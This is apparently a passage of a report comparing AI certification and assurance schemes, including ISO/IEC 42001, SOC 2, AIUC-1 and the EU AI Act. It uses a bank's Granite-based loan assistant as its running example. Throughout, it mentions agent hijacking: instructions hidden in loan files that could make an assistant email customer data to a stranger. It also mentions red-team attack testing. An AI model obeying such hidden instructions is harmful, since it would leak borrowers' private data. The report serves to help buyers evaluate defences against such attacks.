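2. It estimates how likely the leak is and what the consequences would be for IBM, for individuals and for society.
3. It chooses controls, which are measures that change the risk, and compares them with the list in Annex A to make sure it hasn't overlooked a necessary one.
4. It writes a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for including some and excluding others.
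5. The responsible managers approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains.

Annex A contains 38 controls in nine groups, which run from policies and staff roles to training data, incident reports and suppliers. Most require the organisation to define, document or assess something, such as a process for recording where data came from or a plan for telling users about incidents. An organisation doesn't have to adopt all 38, and it can design its own controls. A firm that only uses other companies' models might exclude the control on preparing training data and explain why in its statement of applicability.

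### Who decides what is good enough

Control A.6.2.4, on testing, requires the organisation to define how it will verify and validate an AI system, and to specify criteria for doing so. The accompanying guidance leaves the organisation to decide what error rates are acceptable. In its example, an organisation chooses the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and sets the value it expects its system to reach. If the system can't meet the criteria, the organisation should reconsider its use or "manage the deficiencies".

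The guidance treats security the same way, telling organisations to identify threats specific to AI. Its examples are data poisoning, model stealing and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model. Agent hijacking isn't among them, but the list isn't exhaustive and a careful developer would add it.

One developer might refuse to release a model that attackers can hijack in more than 1% of attempts in its own test, while another accepts 20%. Both can conform to ISO/IEC 42001 if they assess the risk, run the tests they planned, record the results and act on them. An auditor could object if the second developer's limit contradicted its own policy or a legal duty, but the standard itself sets no limit, so the two developers' certificates would look alike to the bank.

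According to the AIQI Consortium, a new company may get a certificate before it is fully operational if it can show that its policies, procedures and governance are in place. This would not be possible if the certificate depended on how a finished model performed.

There is a reasonable case for leaving numerical pass marks out of a standard. A loan assistant and a system that analyses X-rays need different tests, and attacks change faster than committees can revise a standard. CAISI's new attacks on one Claude model succeeded far more often than the existing ones, so a pass mark based on the older attacks would have been misleading almost immediately. A requirement to keep reassessing risks stays useful for longer, but buyers then need to see the developer's criteria and results as well as the certificate.

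### How the audit works

The general rules for certifying management systems are in ISO/IEC 17021-1. The first audit has two stages. In stage 1 the auditors read the organisation's documents and judge whether it is ready for stage 2. In stage 2 they look for evidence that people follow the documented procedures and that the procedures work. If the organisation passes, the certificate lasts three years. The auditors return at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which covers only part of the system, and carry out a fuller recertification audit before the certificate expires.

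Auditors work from samples. At IBM they might pick several Granite releases and ask for each one's test plan, results and approval. They might also trace one complaint from receipt to correction, and ask an engineer what to do if a dataset contains personal records. IBM's release rule, an average score of at least 0.8 on the AttaQ set of harmful prompts, would be easy to audit. A release with no recorded score would be a nonconformity, which is a failure to meet a requirement. A score of 0.81 would satisfy the rule, and the auditors would not need to decide whether it is good enough for a bank. They could complete all these checks without prompting Granite.

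A nonconformity is major if it casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its intended results, and minor otherwise. Before issuing a certificate, the certifier must verify that the organisation has corrected any major nonconformities, but it can accept a plan to correct minor ones.

#### Extra rules for AI auditors

ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (ISO/IEC 42006, 2025) adds rules for firms that certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001. A certifier may not advise its clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, whatever those audits are called, or outsource the certification work.

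Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI, and 24 hours of relevant training. The team as a whole must understand the kind of AI it is auditing. Until the end of 2027, a team leader can count experience of ISO/IEC 27001 audits in place of AI audits, because few people have led enough AI audits yet. Someone with one year of AI experience can check that a developer ran the security tests it planned, but judging whether those tests used strong enough attacks is much harder, as the hijacking research shows.

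Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the client will withhold any relevant information, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier decides it can't audit the system properly without that information, the audit can't go ahead until the client grants access. The rule doesn't require auditors to examine the code or data in every case.

IBM writes that ANAB, a US accreditation body, recognised Schellman for this work in 2024. ISO published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025, so a buyer could ask Schellman whether its audit of IBM followed the new standard.

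### The Granite certificate

IBM's certificate covers the AI management system for its Granite language models. Schellman carried out the audit, and the whole process took less than three months. That is plausible for a company that already had policies, records and a long relationship with the auditor, but it would be very little time to establish how a family of language models behaves.

IBM's announcement reports "zero non-conformities", while *IBM's Open Source AI Security Baseline Framework*, a later post by Le Hors and Leist on IBM's developer site, reports "zero major non-conformities". Leist also co-wrote the announcement. Both statements are true if the auditors found nothing wrong, but only the second is true if they found minor faults. Audits often find minor faults, and these don't prevent certification. But a fault in how releases are tested would matter more to the bank than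 one in how documents are numbered, so the bank should ask IBM what, if anything, the auditors found.

IBM's accounts of what Schellman certified also differ. Its page on trust and security correctly describes the management system as certified. In the announcement, David Cox, who heads IBM's work on AI models, calls Granite "the first open model family to meet that bar". In IBM's article on the launch of Granite 4.0, Soule says the largest model "comes ISO certified" and speaks of an "ISO-certified open-source model". That last phrase is wrong because Schellman, not ISO, issued the certificate, which covers a management system rather than a model.

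The post by Le Hors and Leist also introduces the AI Baseline, a checklist that IBM based on its practices for Granite and published for other open-source projects to use. The checklist shows buyers what kinds of procedure IBM considers necessary, which they could not learn from the certificate alone.

#### Why the mark can't go on the product

Certifiers have long had rules against this confusion. Slides from IAS (2021), an accreditation body, explain that under ISO/IEC 17021-1 a client may not put a management-system mark on a product or its packaging, or use it in any other way that people could interpret as "denoting product conformity". The standard also covers wording, and requires certifiers to forbid their clients, by contract, from referring to a certificate in a way that implies the certifier has certified a product.

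NQA lets clients show its mark on packaging or in accompanying information only if it is clear to everyone that the certificate is for the management system. Bureau Veritas tells clients with ISO/IEC 27001 and similar certificates that the mark covers "your management system, not your products". The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Chapter 30 BIS Mark and Accreditation Mark* (2020) bans the term "ISO certified". ISO asks organisations not to suggest that ISO has certified their company, product or service.

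These certifiers' rules bind only their own clients, and IBM is Schellman's client. But Schellman must also apply ISO/IEC 17021-1, and it is hard to see how "ISO-certified open-source model" fits that standard's rule against implying product certification. ISO/IEC 42006 now makes the rule explicit for AI by requiring the certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services.

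#### What product certification would involve

Bodies that certify products work under a different standard, ISO/IEC 17065. They evaluate a defined product against requirements for that product, usually with tests, and may then allow the maker to put a mark on it. A product certificate for Granite would name the model version and the requirement, such as a maximum success rate for attacks in a specified hijacking test. If the model failed the test, IBM could not get the certificate by documenting the failure and accepting the risk.

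According to ISO, a product certification scheme can include an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as part of its evidence, so the certifier doesn't have to repeat the audit. A factory audit helps a coffee-pot certifier in a similar way, because it gives some assurance that later pots will resemble the few the laboratory tested.

### ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2

#### ISO/IEC 27001

ISO/IEC 27001 is the standard for managing information security, which means keeping information confidential, accurate and available. Its method is similar to that of ISO/IEC 42001. The organisation sets a scope, assesses risks, chooses controls and explains its choices in a statement of applicability. The current edition lists 93 controls for areas such as system access, backups, staff, suppliers and responding to security incidents.

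None of the 93 controls is specific to AI, but many are relevant to it. A model developer can use them to keep intruders from altering the weights before release, and a hosting company can use them to protect the loan files that customers send. If the bank uses a hosted model, the host's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is relevant evidence about who can access those files. If the bank runs Granite on its own servers, its own information security matters more.

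The controls do less against hijacking. A hidden instruction could make the loan assistant email a customer's file to a stranger using only the permissions the bank gave it, without anyone stealing a password or breaking into a server. A good security team would limit those permissions, and ISO/IEC 27001 provides a framework for doing so, but the certificate doesn't show that the team considered this attack.

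#### SOC 2 reports

A SOC 2 report gives an independent accountant's opinion on the controls that a service company uses to protect its customers' systems and data. The accountant issues a report rather than a certificate, although suppliers sometimes call themselves "SOC 2 certified". According to *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026), the examination follows the standards of the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, and can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report covers security, and the company chooses which of the other four to add.

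In a type 1 report, the accountant judges whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. In a type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. Suppose a hosting company promises that only approved staff can read customers' prompts. The accountant might sample the employees who have access and look for each one's approval. If two approvals are missing, the report lists this as an exception, even if the overall opinion is favourable.

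A type 2 report, if it is genuine, therefore gives the bank much more information than a one-page certificate. The bank should read the description of the system, the exceptions, the controls that the supplier expects customers to operate themselves, and any subcontractors that the accountant left out. A company that hosts Granite on another firm's cloud, for example, may have left that firm's controls out of its report. If the bank downloads the weights and runs them itself, a report on IBM's hosted service does not cover the bank's own servers.

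AI is only now becoming an explicit part of these examinations. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting* advises that AI can become relevant when a company uses it to deliver a service, operate controls or monitor systems, and that auditors may then have to consider data quality, the model's reliability and bias. In October 2026 the AICPA proposed new criteria. Their points of focus, which are things to consider under each criterion, cover AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning and the management of training data. Umesh reports that the AICPA will take comments until 15 January 2027, and that the criteria, if approved, would apply to examinations starting on or after 31 December 2027. Companies could adopt them earlier. In November the AICPA also proposed changes to how a company must describe its system in a report (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed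 Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*).

The proposal would make auditors more likely to ask about hidden instructions in loan files, but it may not guarantee that they do. According to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, a company's controls need not address every point of focus, because the auditor judges whether they meet the criterion as a whole. If the AICPA keeps that approach, a report from 2028 could still leave out prompt manipulation. A report that covers it would describe the supplier's controls, such as a filter and a procedure for reviewing alerts, but would not have to give an attack success rate. The AICPA and the company behind AIUC-1 are separately piloting a certification for AI systems and agents, which the Journal of Accountancy expects to launch fully in early 2027.

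### The case for certifying the organisation

If a researcher discovers that a certain prompt makes Granite print personal details from its training data, what happens next depends on IBM's procedures. Annex A includes controls for receiving reports of harm from outsiders, telling users about incidents and tracing where data came from. Clause 10 requires the organisation to look for the cause and check whether similar faults exist elsewhere. If IBM has these in place, the report reaches someone whose job is to act on it, that person can find the dataset, and the bank is told about the problem. At a developer without them, the researcher's email might sit in a general inbox, and testing whether the current model can be hijacked would not reveal this difference.

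Model tests also go out of date quickly, while a management system still applies to the next release. A developer that has to plan, record and approve its tests is less likely to skip them when a deadline approaches, and it knows that an auditor will return within the year. Auditors can also see material that the public can't. IBM gave Schellman access to training data that it doesn't release, so an outsider has at least had the chance to compare IBM's account of its data with the data itself.

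These are good reasons to prefer a certified developer to an otherwise similar one without a certificate. They indicate how IBM is likely to behave, and from that the bank may reasonably expect somewhat better models, though how much better is unknown. ISO/IEC 42001 warns in its definition of a control that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". Even if IBM has trained Granite to ignore hidden instructions, tested it and recorded the results, a skilled attacker may still hijack it. The second premise of the bank's argument from certificate to reliance fails because an organisation can meet every requirement of ISO/IEC 42001 and still release a model that attackers can easily hijack.

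IBM also can't assess every use of Granite. Under the standard's guidance, organisations should consider whether an AI system could keep people from getting loans. IBM can consider this in general, but only the bank knows who its applicants are, what the assistant tells them and who checks the letters. To get the standard's benefits for its own assistant, the bank has to apply the standard to itself, including the control on checking that what its suppliers provide fits its approach to AI.

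### How to read a scope statement

A certificate's scope statement specifies which activities the certifier audited. IBM states on its trust and security page that "the Granite AI Management System (AIMS) for the IBM Granite language models" is certified under ISO 42001. The certificate covers the system IBM uses to manage its work on the Granite models, not the models themselves.

The phrase "language models" also limits what the certificate covers. On the same page, IBM mentions Granite models for time series, such as sales figures, which the wording leaves out. It also promotes Granite Guardian, a set of models that check prompts and answers for risks. These process language, so the wording may or may not include them, and a bank that plans to use one as a filter should ask whether it is covered. The wording doesn't mention IBM's hosting service, and it has no verb to show which activities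 are certified. A certificate for developing models would not necessarily cover hosting them or supporting customers who use them.

The bank should therefore ask for the certificate itself, which should give:

- the legal name and locations of the certified organisation, which can be a single department of a large company;
- the activities and products or services in scope;
- the certification body and its accreditation;
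- the dates of issue and expiry;
- the version of the statement of applicability.

The bank can next request that statement of applicability to check whether IBM included the controls on testing (A.6.2.4), the origin of data (A.7.5) and incidents (A.8.4), and to read the reasons for any exclusions. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to make its necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate", so IBM may refuse or ask for a confidentiality agreement.

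If A.6.2.4 is on the list, the bank knows that IBM has criteria for testing its models, but not what they are. The bank should ask IBM whether the criteria cover agent hijacking, which attacks IBM used, what success rate it accepts, and what the version of Granite the bank downloaded scored.

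## Certificates about the product

A bank that wants a certificate for Granite itself, not just for how IBM manages its work, will have trouble finding one. None of the best-known voluntary schemes in late 2026 certifies that a foundation model is secure, although a smaller or national scheme may. AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025, certifies AI agents, so its tests cover a whole system, including its instructions and tools. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) covers firms that train foundation models, but it guides auditors in assessing a firm's controls rather than its models.

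Fairly Trained, a non-profit founded in 2024, does certify generative models, but only for whether their developers had the right to use their training data. One of the first language models to qualify was KL3M, which was designed for legal work. The certificate does not cover security, so a certified model could still follow instructions hidden in a loan file.

Fairly Trained can certify a model separately from the products built on it because its requirement concerns how the model was trained, such as whether the developer had permission to use a book. What customers later do with the model doesn't affect this. A security certifier first has to decide what to test, because whether an attacker can hijack the model depends on the instructions and tools that customers add.

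### Why the object is hard to define

The bank can identify its copy of Granite exactly by its hash, but a certifier can't test the weights without adding serving software, settings, instructions and tools. If the certifier used one standard set of these, the certificate would be of some use to everyone who downloads Granite, but it might be a poor guide to an assistant with different instructions and tools. Testing the bank's finished assistant instead would be much more useful to the bank, but of little use to anyone else.

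ISO and IEC are preparing guidance for organisations that set up certification schemes for AI systems. The guidance was a working draft in 2024, and by 2026 it was in public enquiry as a draft international standard, ISO/IEC DIS 42007. DAkkS, Germany's accreditation body, expects publication in late 2027. Suppliers won't be able to get a certificate for meeting the guidance itself.

The 2024 draft lists 25 properties that a scheme might assess, from accuracy and privacy to truthfulness and security. Some commentators objected that evaluating a system for all 25 would be nearly impossible. The ISO/IEC drafters replied that each scheme would probably choose only a few, and that a property can stay on the list only if someone can describe it in a measurable way.

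"Secure" is not yet measurable in this sense. One scheme might define it as a maximum success rate for attacks that use hidden instructions, and another as the use of passwords and encryption. Both could issue a certificate for "security", but only the first would help the bank guard against hijacking.

A separate ISO/IEC proposal, NP 26741, would standardise how assessors describe the AI systems they assess. At present, their descriptions differ in structure, terminology and detail, which makes results hard to compare. Each description would have to include a minimum set of elements, such as the system's boundaries, intended function and operating environment.

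For the loan assistant, the description might name the version of Granite, the bank's instructions, the store of loan files, the email tool and the staff who approve letters. It would also have to specify whether the system includes a filter that another company runs. Assessors who disagreed on this could get very different attack success rates for what the bank considers one product. The proposal sets no security requirements or assessment procedures. Like DIS 42007, it concerns AI systems, so anyone certifying a model alone would have to adapt it.

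### AIUC-1

In July 2026, AIUC sent its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC argued there that assessing the foundation model alone can't establish whether a company properly controls the system it has built. Its scheme, AIUC-1, therefore treats the model as something the company gets from a supplier. The company must look into how that supplier handles data, privacy, security and compliance, but checking the signature on a model file is optional.

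The July 2026 version has 51 requirements in six groups: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and effects on society. Some are mandatory and others optional, and which ones apply also depends on what the agent can do. Under each requirement, AIUC lists measures that a company should take and others that it may take.

Several requirements bear directly on the bank's worries:

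- The company must limit the data an agent can reach according to its task, its role and the user's role.
- It must have safeguards against leaks of personal data through the agent's answers and logs.
- It must restrict the agent's use of tools, so that the agent can't take unauthorised actions.
- It must have outside experts test that use of tools at least every three months.
- It must have a programme of attacks on the agent, including hidden instructions, which AIUC says should run at least quarterly.

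An organisation can get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without an outsider ever attacking its model, so these testing requirements are a real addition.

The wording is still easy to misread. One requirement is to prevent "cross-customer data exposure". AIUC's examples concern a supplier that serves several businesses, such as two competing banks that use the same hosted assistant. The phrase also sounds like the bank's fear that one borrower's details will end up in another's letter, but a supplier could separate the two banks' data perfectly while the assistant mixed up borrowers within each bank.

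Some safeguards that a bank might take for granted are optional, such as flagging high-risk outputs for a person to review, letting users stop the agent while it is working, and requiring human approval of sensitive actions. An agent that sends letters without anyone checking them could therefore qualify if it met the other requirements.

None of the 51 requirements sets a maximum attack success rate. AIUC gives the example of an agent that might issue a refund without authorisation. A tester tries to make it do so, and the report lists the pass criteria, findings, fixes, retest results and remaining risk. The financial institution then decides whether it can accept that risk, which it can't judge from the certificate alone.

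#### How a company gets the certificate

The first auditor that AIUC accredited was Schellman, the firm that audited IBM for ISO/IEC 42001. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes the process, which usually takes four to eight weeks:

1. The parties define which agents the assessment will cover.
2. AIUC compares the company's policies, documents and safeguards with the standard and identifies gaps.
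3. AIUC works with the company to fill the gaps, which can mean rewriting policies or changing the software.
4. AIUC attacks the agent and tests it for other faults, such as invented facts and unsafe use of tools.
5. The outside auditor evaluates the evidence and judges whether the company meets the standard.

The audit covers the company's procedures as well as the agent. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* calls it an "Operational Controls Audit" that includes governance, policies and processes. According to Sensiba, another auditor, the final report goes to AIUC, which issues the certificate.

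The certificate lasts 12 months, and *AIUC-1 Certification*, published by Fin, which holds one, explains that the agent must undergo technical testing at least every three months to keep it. That is much more often than the yearly visits under ISO/IEC 42001, which suits a field where new attacks keep appearing. However, Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* notes that AIUC has published no procedure for a company that fails a retest. A buyer therefore can't tell whether such a company would lose its certificate at once or have months to repair the agent.

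*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by the security specialist Zeltser, advises buyers to ask for the latest retest results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. It also warns that suppliers can meet some of the requirements on safety and on effects on society with documents alone. The bank should therefore ask the supplier which requirements it met by passing a test and which by showing a policy.

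#### Which products have certificates

The products certified so far are agents and applications that companies have built with models. KPMG (2026) names Fin, which makes a customer-service agent, Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, and the coding tools Cursor and Lovable. ElevenLabs holds a certificate for its voice agents, and Fieldguide holds one for agents that help auditors (Fieldguide, 2026). A certificate for Cursor, for example, would not transfer to another product that used the same model.

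KPMG's own certificate, announced in August 2026, covers aIQ Capture, an agent that interviews the firm's staff by voice and summarises what they know. The agent went through more than 900 tests on topics including hidden and open attempts to manipulate it, invented facts, harmful content and questions in high-risk areas. Aisha Tahirkheli, a KPMG principal who oversees responsible AI, told CFO Dive that the tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities. Tahirkheli also said that the certification "doesn't actually eliminate or provide immunity from risks".

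The 900 tests covered several kinds of failure, so each kind was tested fewer than 900 times. If a quarter of the tests (225) were attempts at manipulation and none succeeded, the true success rate of such attempts could still be as high as about 1.3%, at 95% confidence. It could be higher still if the attempts were not independent. KPMG's reported result is also weaker than "none succeeded", because it allows for minor faults.

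The same caution applies to the size of AIUC's test library. Mindgard, which sells attack testing and so has both expertise and a commercial interest in the field, says the library contains more than 5,000 scenarios, but that many are variations on one attack, such as the same hidden instruction in several languages. It adds that the scenarios' value depends on how well they fit the agent's tools and permissions. For example, thousands of attacks on a voice agent would show little about an assistant that reads loan files and sends email.

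### One company in several roles

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Under ISO/IEC 42001, separate bodies write the standard, issue the certificates and check the certifiers. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 is called a "standard" on AIUC's own authority, because no outside accreditation body backs it. Zack Korman, a security researcher, argues that AIUC's combination of roles creates conflicts of interest at every step.

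In the process Schellman describes, AIUC helps a company fill the gaps in its safeguards, then tests whether the safeguards work. This creates a conflict of interest, because if they fail, AIUC has to find fault with work it helped to do and disappoint a client. To prevent this conflict, the rules for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers forbid them to advise their clients, but those rules don't bind AIUC. Schellman stresses that it acts only as an assessor and gives no advice. That protects the audit but not the tests, which AIUC runs.

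Zeltser compares AIUC-1 with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies paid the agencies that rated them, which contributed to inflated ratings. Similarly, a supplier seeking an AIUC-1 certificate chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. The supplier also has a lot of freedom to choose what the auditor examines, because AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". A software company might submit its simple question-answering agent and leave out the one that can move money.

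AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would have to cover losses on certified agents. This would be an important difference from the rating agencies, which didn't have to pay when a highly rated bond failed. An insurer also learns from its claims which faults cost money, and can change its tests to look for them.

The strength of this incentive depends on how much of a loss AIUC bears. Mindgard, citing media reports, writes that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. A partner issues the policies and is liable for the claims, and AIUC earns commission, part of which may depend on how low losses are. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company pays a premium of $100,000, AIUC keeps $20,000 of it, and the agent then causes a loss of $2 million. The partner would pay the claim, and AIUC might lose some commission and perhaps the partner's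 confidence. The real contracts may put more of the risk on AIUC than this example does.

Many failures would not lead to an insurance claim. A company can hold the certificate without buying the insurance. A borrower whose details leak may never find out, or may suffer a harm that the policy doesn't cover. An insurer can also protect itself with high premiums, low limits and exclusions, none of which makes the agent safer. The founders' reply therefore weakens the comparison with rating agencies but doesn't answer the criticism, because it applies only to insured losses and the bank also cares about uninsured ones.

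To its credit, AIUC discloses its commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board and writes that certificates should never replace an institution's own judgement. It has also accredited more auditors, including Sensiba (2026) in November, which makes the scheme less dependent on Schellman but also gives suppliers more auditors to choose from. A bank buying an agent has good reason to prefer one that testers have attacked repeatedly. But the bank should read the test report itself and check that it covers the agent, tools and model version it will use.

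#### The partnership with the AICPA

In October 2026 AIUC partnered with the AICPA, the accountants' institute behind SOC 2 reports, on a new certification that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The partners describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026).

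AIUC's tests complement a SOC 2 examination because they might detect that a company's agent obeys hidden instructions, a fault the examination could miss.

The partnership could also make the audits more credible. Accountants who do SOC 2 examinations must follow professional rules on independence, and they can lose their licences for serious breaches. But if AIUC continues to run the tests and issue the AIUC-1 certificates, the main conflict of interest will remain. The AICPA has an interest too, since its members will earn fees from the work. The partners are still piloting the certification, so the bank can't yet ask most suppliers for it.

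### Passing evidence down the supply chain

Assessing every finished product separately repeats a lot of work. If fifty banks build assistants on Granite, fifty assessors may ask IBM the same questions about its training data. The Linux Foundation (2026) launched the Appia Foundation in June to reduce this repetition. Appia plans to publish free specifications in two layers, one with requirements and guidance and one to help assessors do their work. The specifications will include test criteria, evaluation guidelines and a classification of the components of AI systems.

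Each company would show that its own component meets the relevant parts of the specifications, then pass the evidence to the companies that build on that component. For the loan assistant, IBM might supply evidence about Granite, and a cloud company might supply evidence about its servers. The bank would have to assess only what it added, such as its instructions, databases and email tool.

Certifiers of electrical goods already work this way. A certifier of coffee pots can accept a cord that another laboratory has tested, as long as the pot keeps within the cord's rated current, voltage and temperature. Those three ratings are enough because they largely determine whether the cord will overheat. Nobody has found a similarly short list of limits within which a language model is sure to behave as it did in a test. When researchers tried to protect Kimi K2.5 against hijacking, changing only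 the prompt cut the attack success rate by more than half. A rate that IBM measured with its own prompt could therefore be badly wrong for the bank's assistant.

Some of IBM's evidence would apply to the bank's assistant better than the rest. IBM's records of its datasets and its signatures on the model files remain true whatever the bank builds. Its test results can also be useful if the bank knows how IBM got them. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what assessments of advanced models should disclose, including the system tested, the tools it could use, the testers' methods and resources, and their checks on the results. With this information, the bank could see where IBM's test setup differed from its own assistant and focus its testing on those differences.

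Reusing evidence also spreads mistakes. If IBM's test missed a serious weakness, all fifty banks would rely on the same wrong result, whereas at least one of fifty separate assessments might have found it. AIUC warns of a similar danger, "correlated false confidence", when many institutions depend on a few assessors or testing methods.

Appia began with 13 members, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mastercard and Siemens, but not IBM. It had a white paper, but its specifications were still to come, so no supplier could yet show that it met them. The members have their own reasons to want the project to succeed. Model developers would answer fewer questionnaires, and Armilla AI, another member, expects shared criteria to make AI systems easier to insure.

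### Other schemes that test or label AI products

The Cloud Security Alliance runs STAR, a public registry in which suppliers of cloud and AI services document their security and privacy controls. Its AI section, STAR for AI, uses the Alliance's own list of controls, the AI Controls Matrix. Some entries are based on a questionnaire the supplier fills in, and others on an outside assessment. The registry also accepts ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and since June 2026 suppliers have been able to add a mark for AIUC-1, as the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced.

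The bank can conveniently look suppliers up in the registry, but listings can be based on very different kinds of evidence. The AIUC-1 mark shows only that the supplier has the AIUC-1 certificate, so it isn't a second opinion on the agent. The Alliance also contributed to the AIUC-1 standard, so it is not an independent judge of the standard's quality.

Singapore's government launched AI Verify in 2022 as a testing framework with free software. A company checks its AI system against principles such as fairness, robustness and transparency, using technical tests for some and questions about its procedures for others. It then receives a report, but there is no pass mark and no guarantee that the system is safe. Companies can run the tests themselves, which ISO/IEC calls first-party assessment rather than certification.

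The original AI Verify software was for simpler models, such as those that sort applications into classes. Project Moonshot, a later tool from the same programme, tests language models and applications built on them with standard question sets and simulated attacks. The bank could use it on the loan assistant without applying to anyone. The bank would get results about its own system, which no certificate for another company's product can provide, but it would have no independent assessment to show a regulator.

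The table sets these schemes beside the two that cover organisations.

| Scheme | Object | Requirement | Evidence | Assessor | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's AI management system | Assess risks and operate suitable controls | Documents, interviews and sampled records | Certification body | Three years, with an audit at least yearly |
| SOC 2, type 2 | A service company's controls | Security criteria, plus up to four other areas | Tests of the controls over a period | Independent accountant | Covers a past period, often six or twelve months |
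| AIUC-1 | A named AI agent and the controls around it | The applicable ones among 51 requirements | Documents, a controls audit and simulated attacks | AIUC tests, an accredited firm audits, AIUC certifies | 12 months, with tests at least every three |
| STAR for AI | A supplier's controls for its AI services | AI Controls Matrix | Questionnaire answers or outside assessments | The supplier or an outside firm | Depends on the assessment listed |
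| AI Verify | An AI system | Principles such as fairness and robustness, with no pass mark | Technical tests and checks of procedures | Usually the company itself | Describes the system as tested |
| Fairly Trained | A generative model | The right to use the training data | The developer's account of its data and licences | Fairly Trained | Tied to the training data declared |

If the bank builds the loan assistant itself, no existing certificate will cover the assistant, but the bank could apply for AIUC-1 as the company that runs the agent. Schellman suggests that organisations with several agents start with those that act most independently, handle the most sensitive data or could do the most harm. Tahirkheli similarly says that not every agent needs independent certification. An outside test may not be worth the expense for an assistant that drafts letters for a loan officer to check,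 but it is much easier to justify for one that sends the letters itself or influences who gets a loan.

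## What governments require and what their checks show

A supplier without a certificate for its model may tell the bank that the model complies with the EU's AI Act, or that the US government reviewed it before release. The value of such a statement depends on what the government asked for and who checked the supplier's response. Governments have four main instruments.

| Instrument | How it works | Foundation models that face it in December 2026 |
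|---|---|---|
| Duty to document | The developer records or publishes certain information | General-purpose models on the EU market, with fewer duties for open-source ones; the largest models under California law |
| Conformity assessment before sale | The provider or an outside body establishes that a product meets legal requirements | None by themselves; EU rules for high-risk systems built on them start in December 2027 |
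| Pre-release testing | Government staff examine a model before the public gets it | Some closed American models, by agreement with their developers |
| Licence | The developer may not release the product without permission | None under EU or US law, though critics say the American testing works like a licence |

### CE marking and high-risk systems

The CE mark is a manufacturer's statement that a product meets the EU's legal requirements. Under the AI Act, it goes on high-risk AI systems, not on general-purpose models. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act regulates systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. A system's risk depends largely on its intended purpose, and Granite has no single purpose. One customer may use it to draft letters and another to score loan applicants. A supplier that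 offers a foundation model as "CE-marked under the AI Act" is therefore claiming a mark that the Act doesn't provide for such models.

The provider of a high-risk system must meet requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, logging, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity measures must address, where appropriate, data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err. An instruction hidden in a loan file arguably counts as such an input. The Act sets no maximum success rate for attacks.

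For most high-risk uses, the provider assesses its own system:

1. It checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
2. It compares the system's technical documentation with the legal requirements.
3. It checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation.
4. It signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark.

Some systems need a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has approved. *Conformity Assessment (Article 43 EU AI Act)* lists some biometric systems as the main exception to self-assessment. For example, the provider of a system that recognises faces at a distance may assess itself only if it has fully applied the relevant official standards. Otherwise, a notified body reviews its management system and documentation, and can ask for training data and further tests. The certificate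 lasts at most four years. AI in products such as medical devices follows the procedure for those products, which often also involves a notified body.

Credit scoring is one of the uses that providers assess themselves, so a CE mark on a credit-scoring assistant would be a first-party declaration in ISO/IEC's vocabulary, not a certification. If the bank built such an assistant on Granite and used it under its own name, the bank would be the provider and would have to sign the declaration. An assistant that only drafts letters might not need a CE mark.

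A buyer can infer from the mark that an identifiable company has accepted legal responsibility for the declaration. The company must keep the documentation for ten years and show it to an authority on demand, and it can be fined for a false declaration, so it has good reason to be careful. But the buyer of a credit-scoring system can't infer from the mark that any outsider has examined the system, let alone tested it with attacks.

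Providers of high-risk systems don't have to do any of this yet. The EU postponed the rules in July 2026, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. A CE mark on an AI product today most likely concerns another law, such as the one on medical devices. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a type of system that is lawfully on the market before the deadline can stay there without new duties until its design changes significantly. A credit-scoring system that a bank buys in 2028 could therefore be legal without a CE mark under the Act.

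### The missing standards

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the new dates because neither the technical standards nor the national arrangements for conformity assessment were ready in time, according to its recital 2.

The standards matter because the Act's own requirements are general. For example, it requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, which the standards have to turn into something a provider can check. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a standard. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission then reviews the text and, if it reflects the law accurately, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The text then becomes a harmonised standard, and a provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume the provider meets the legal requirements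 the standard covers.

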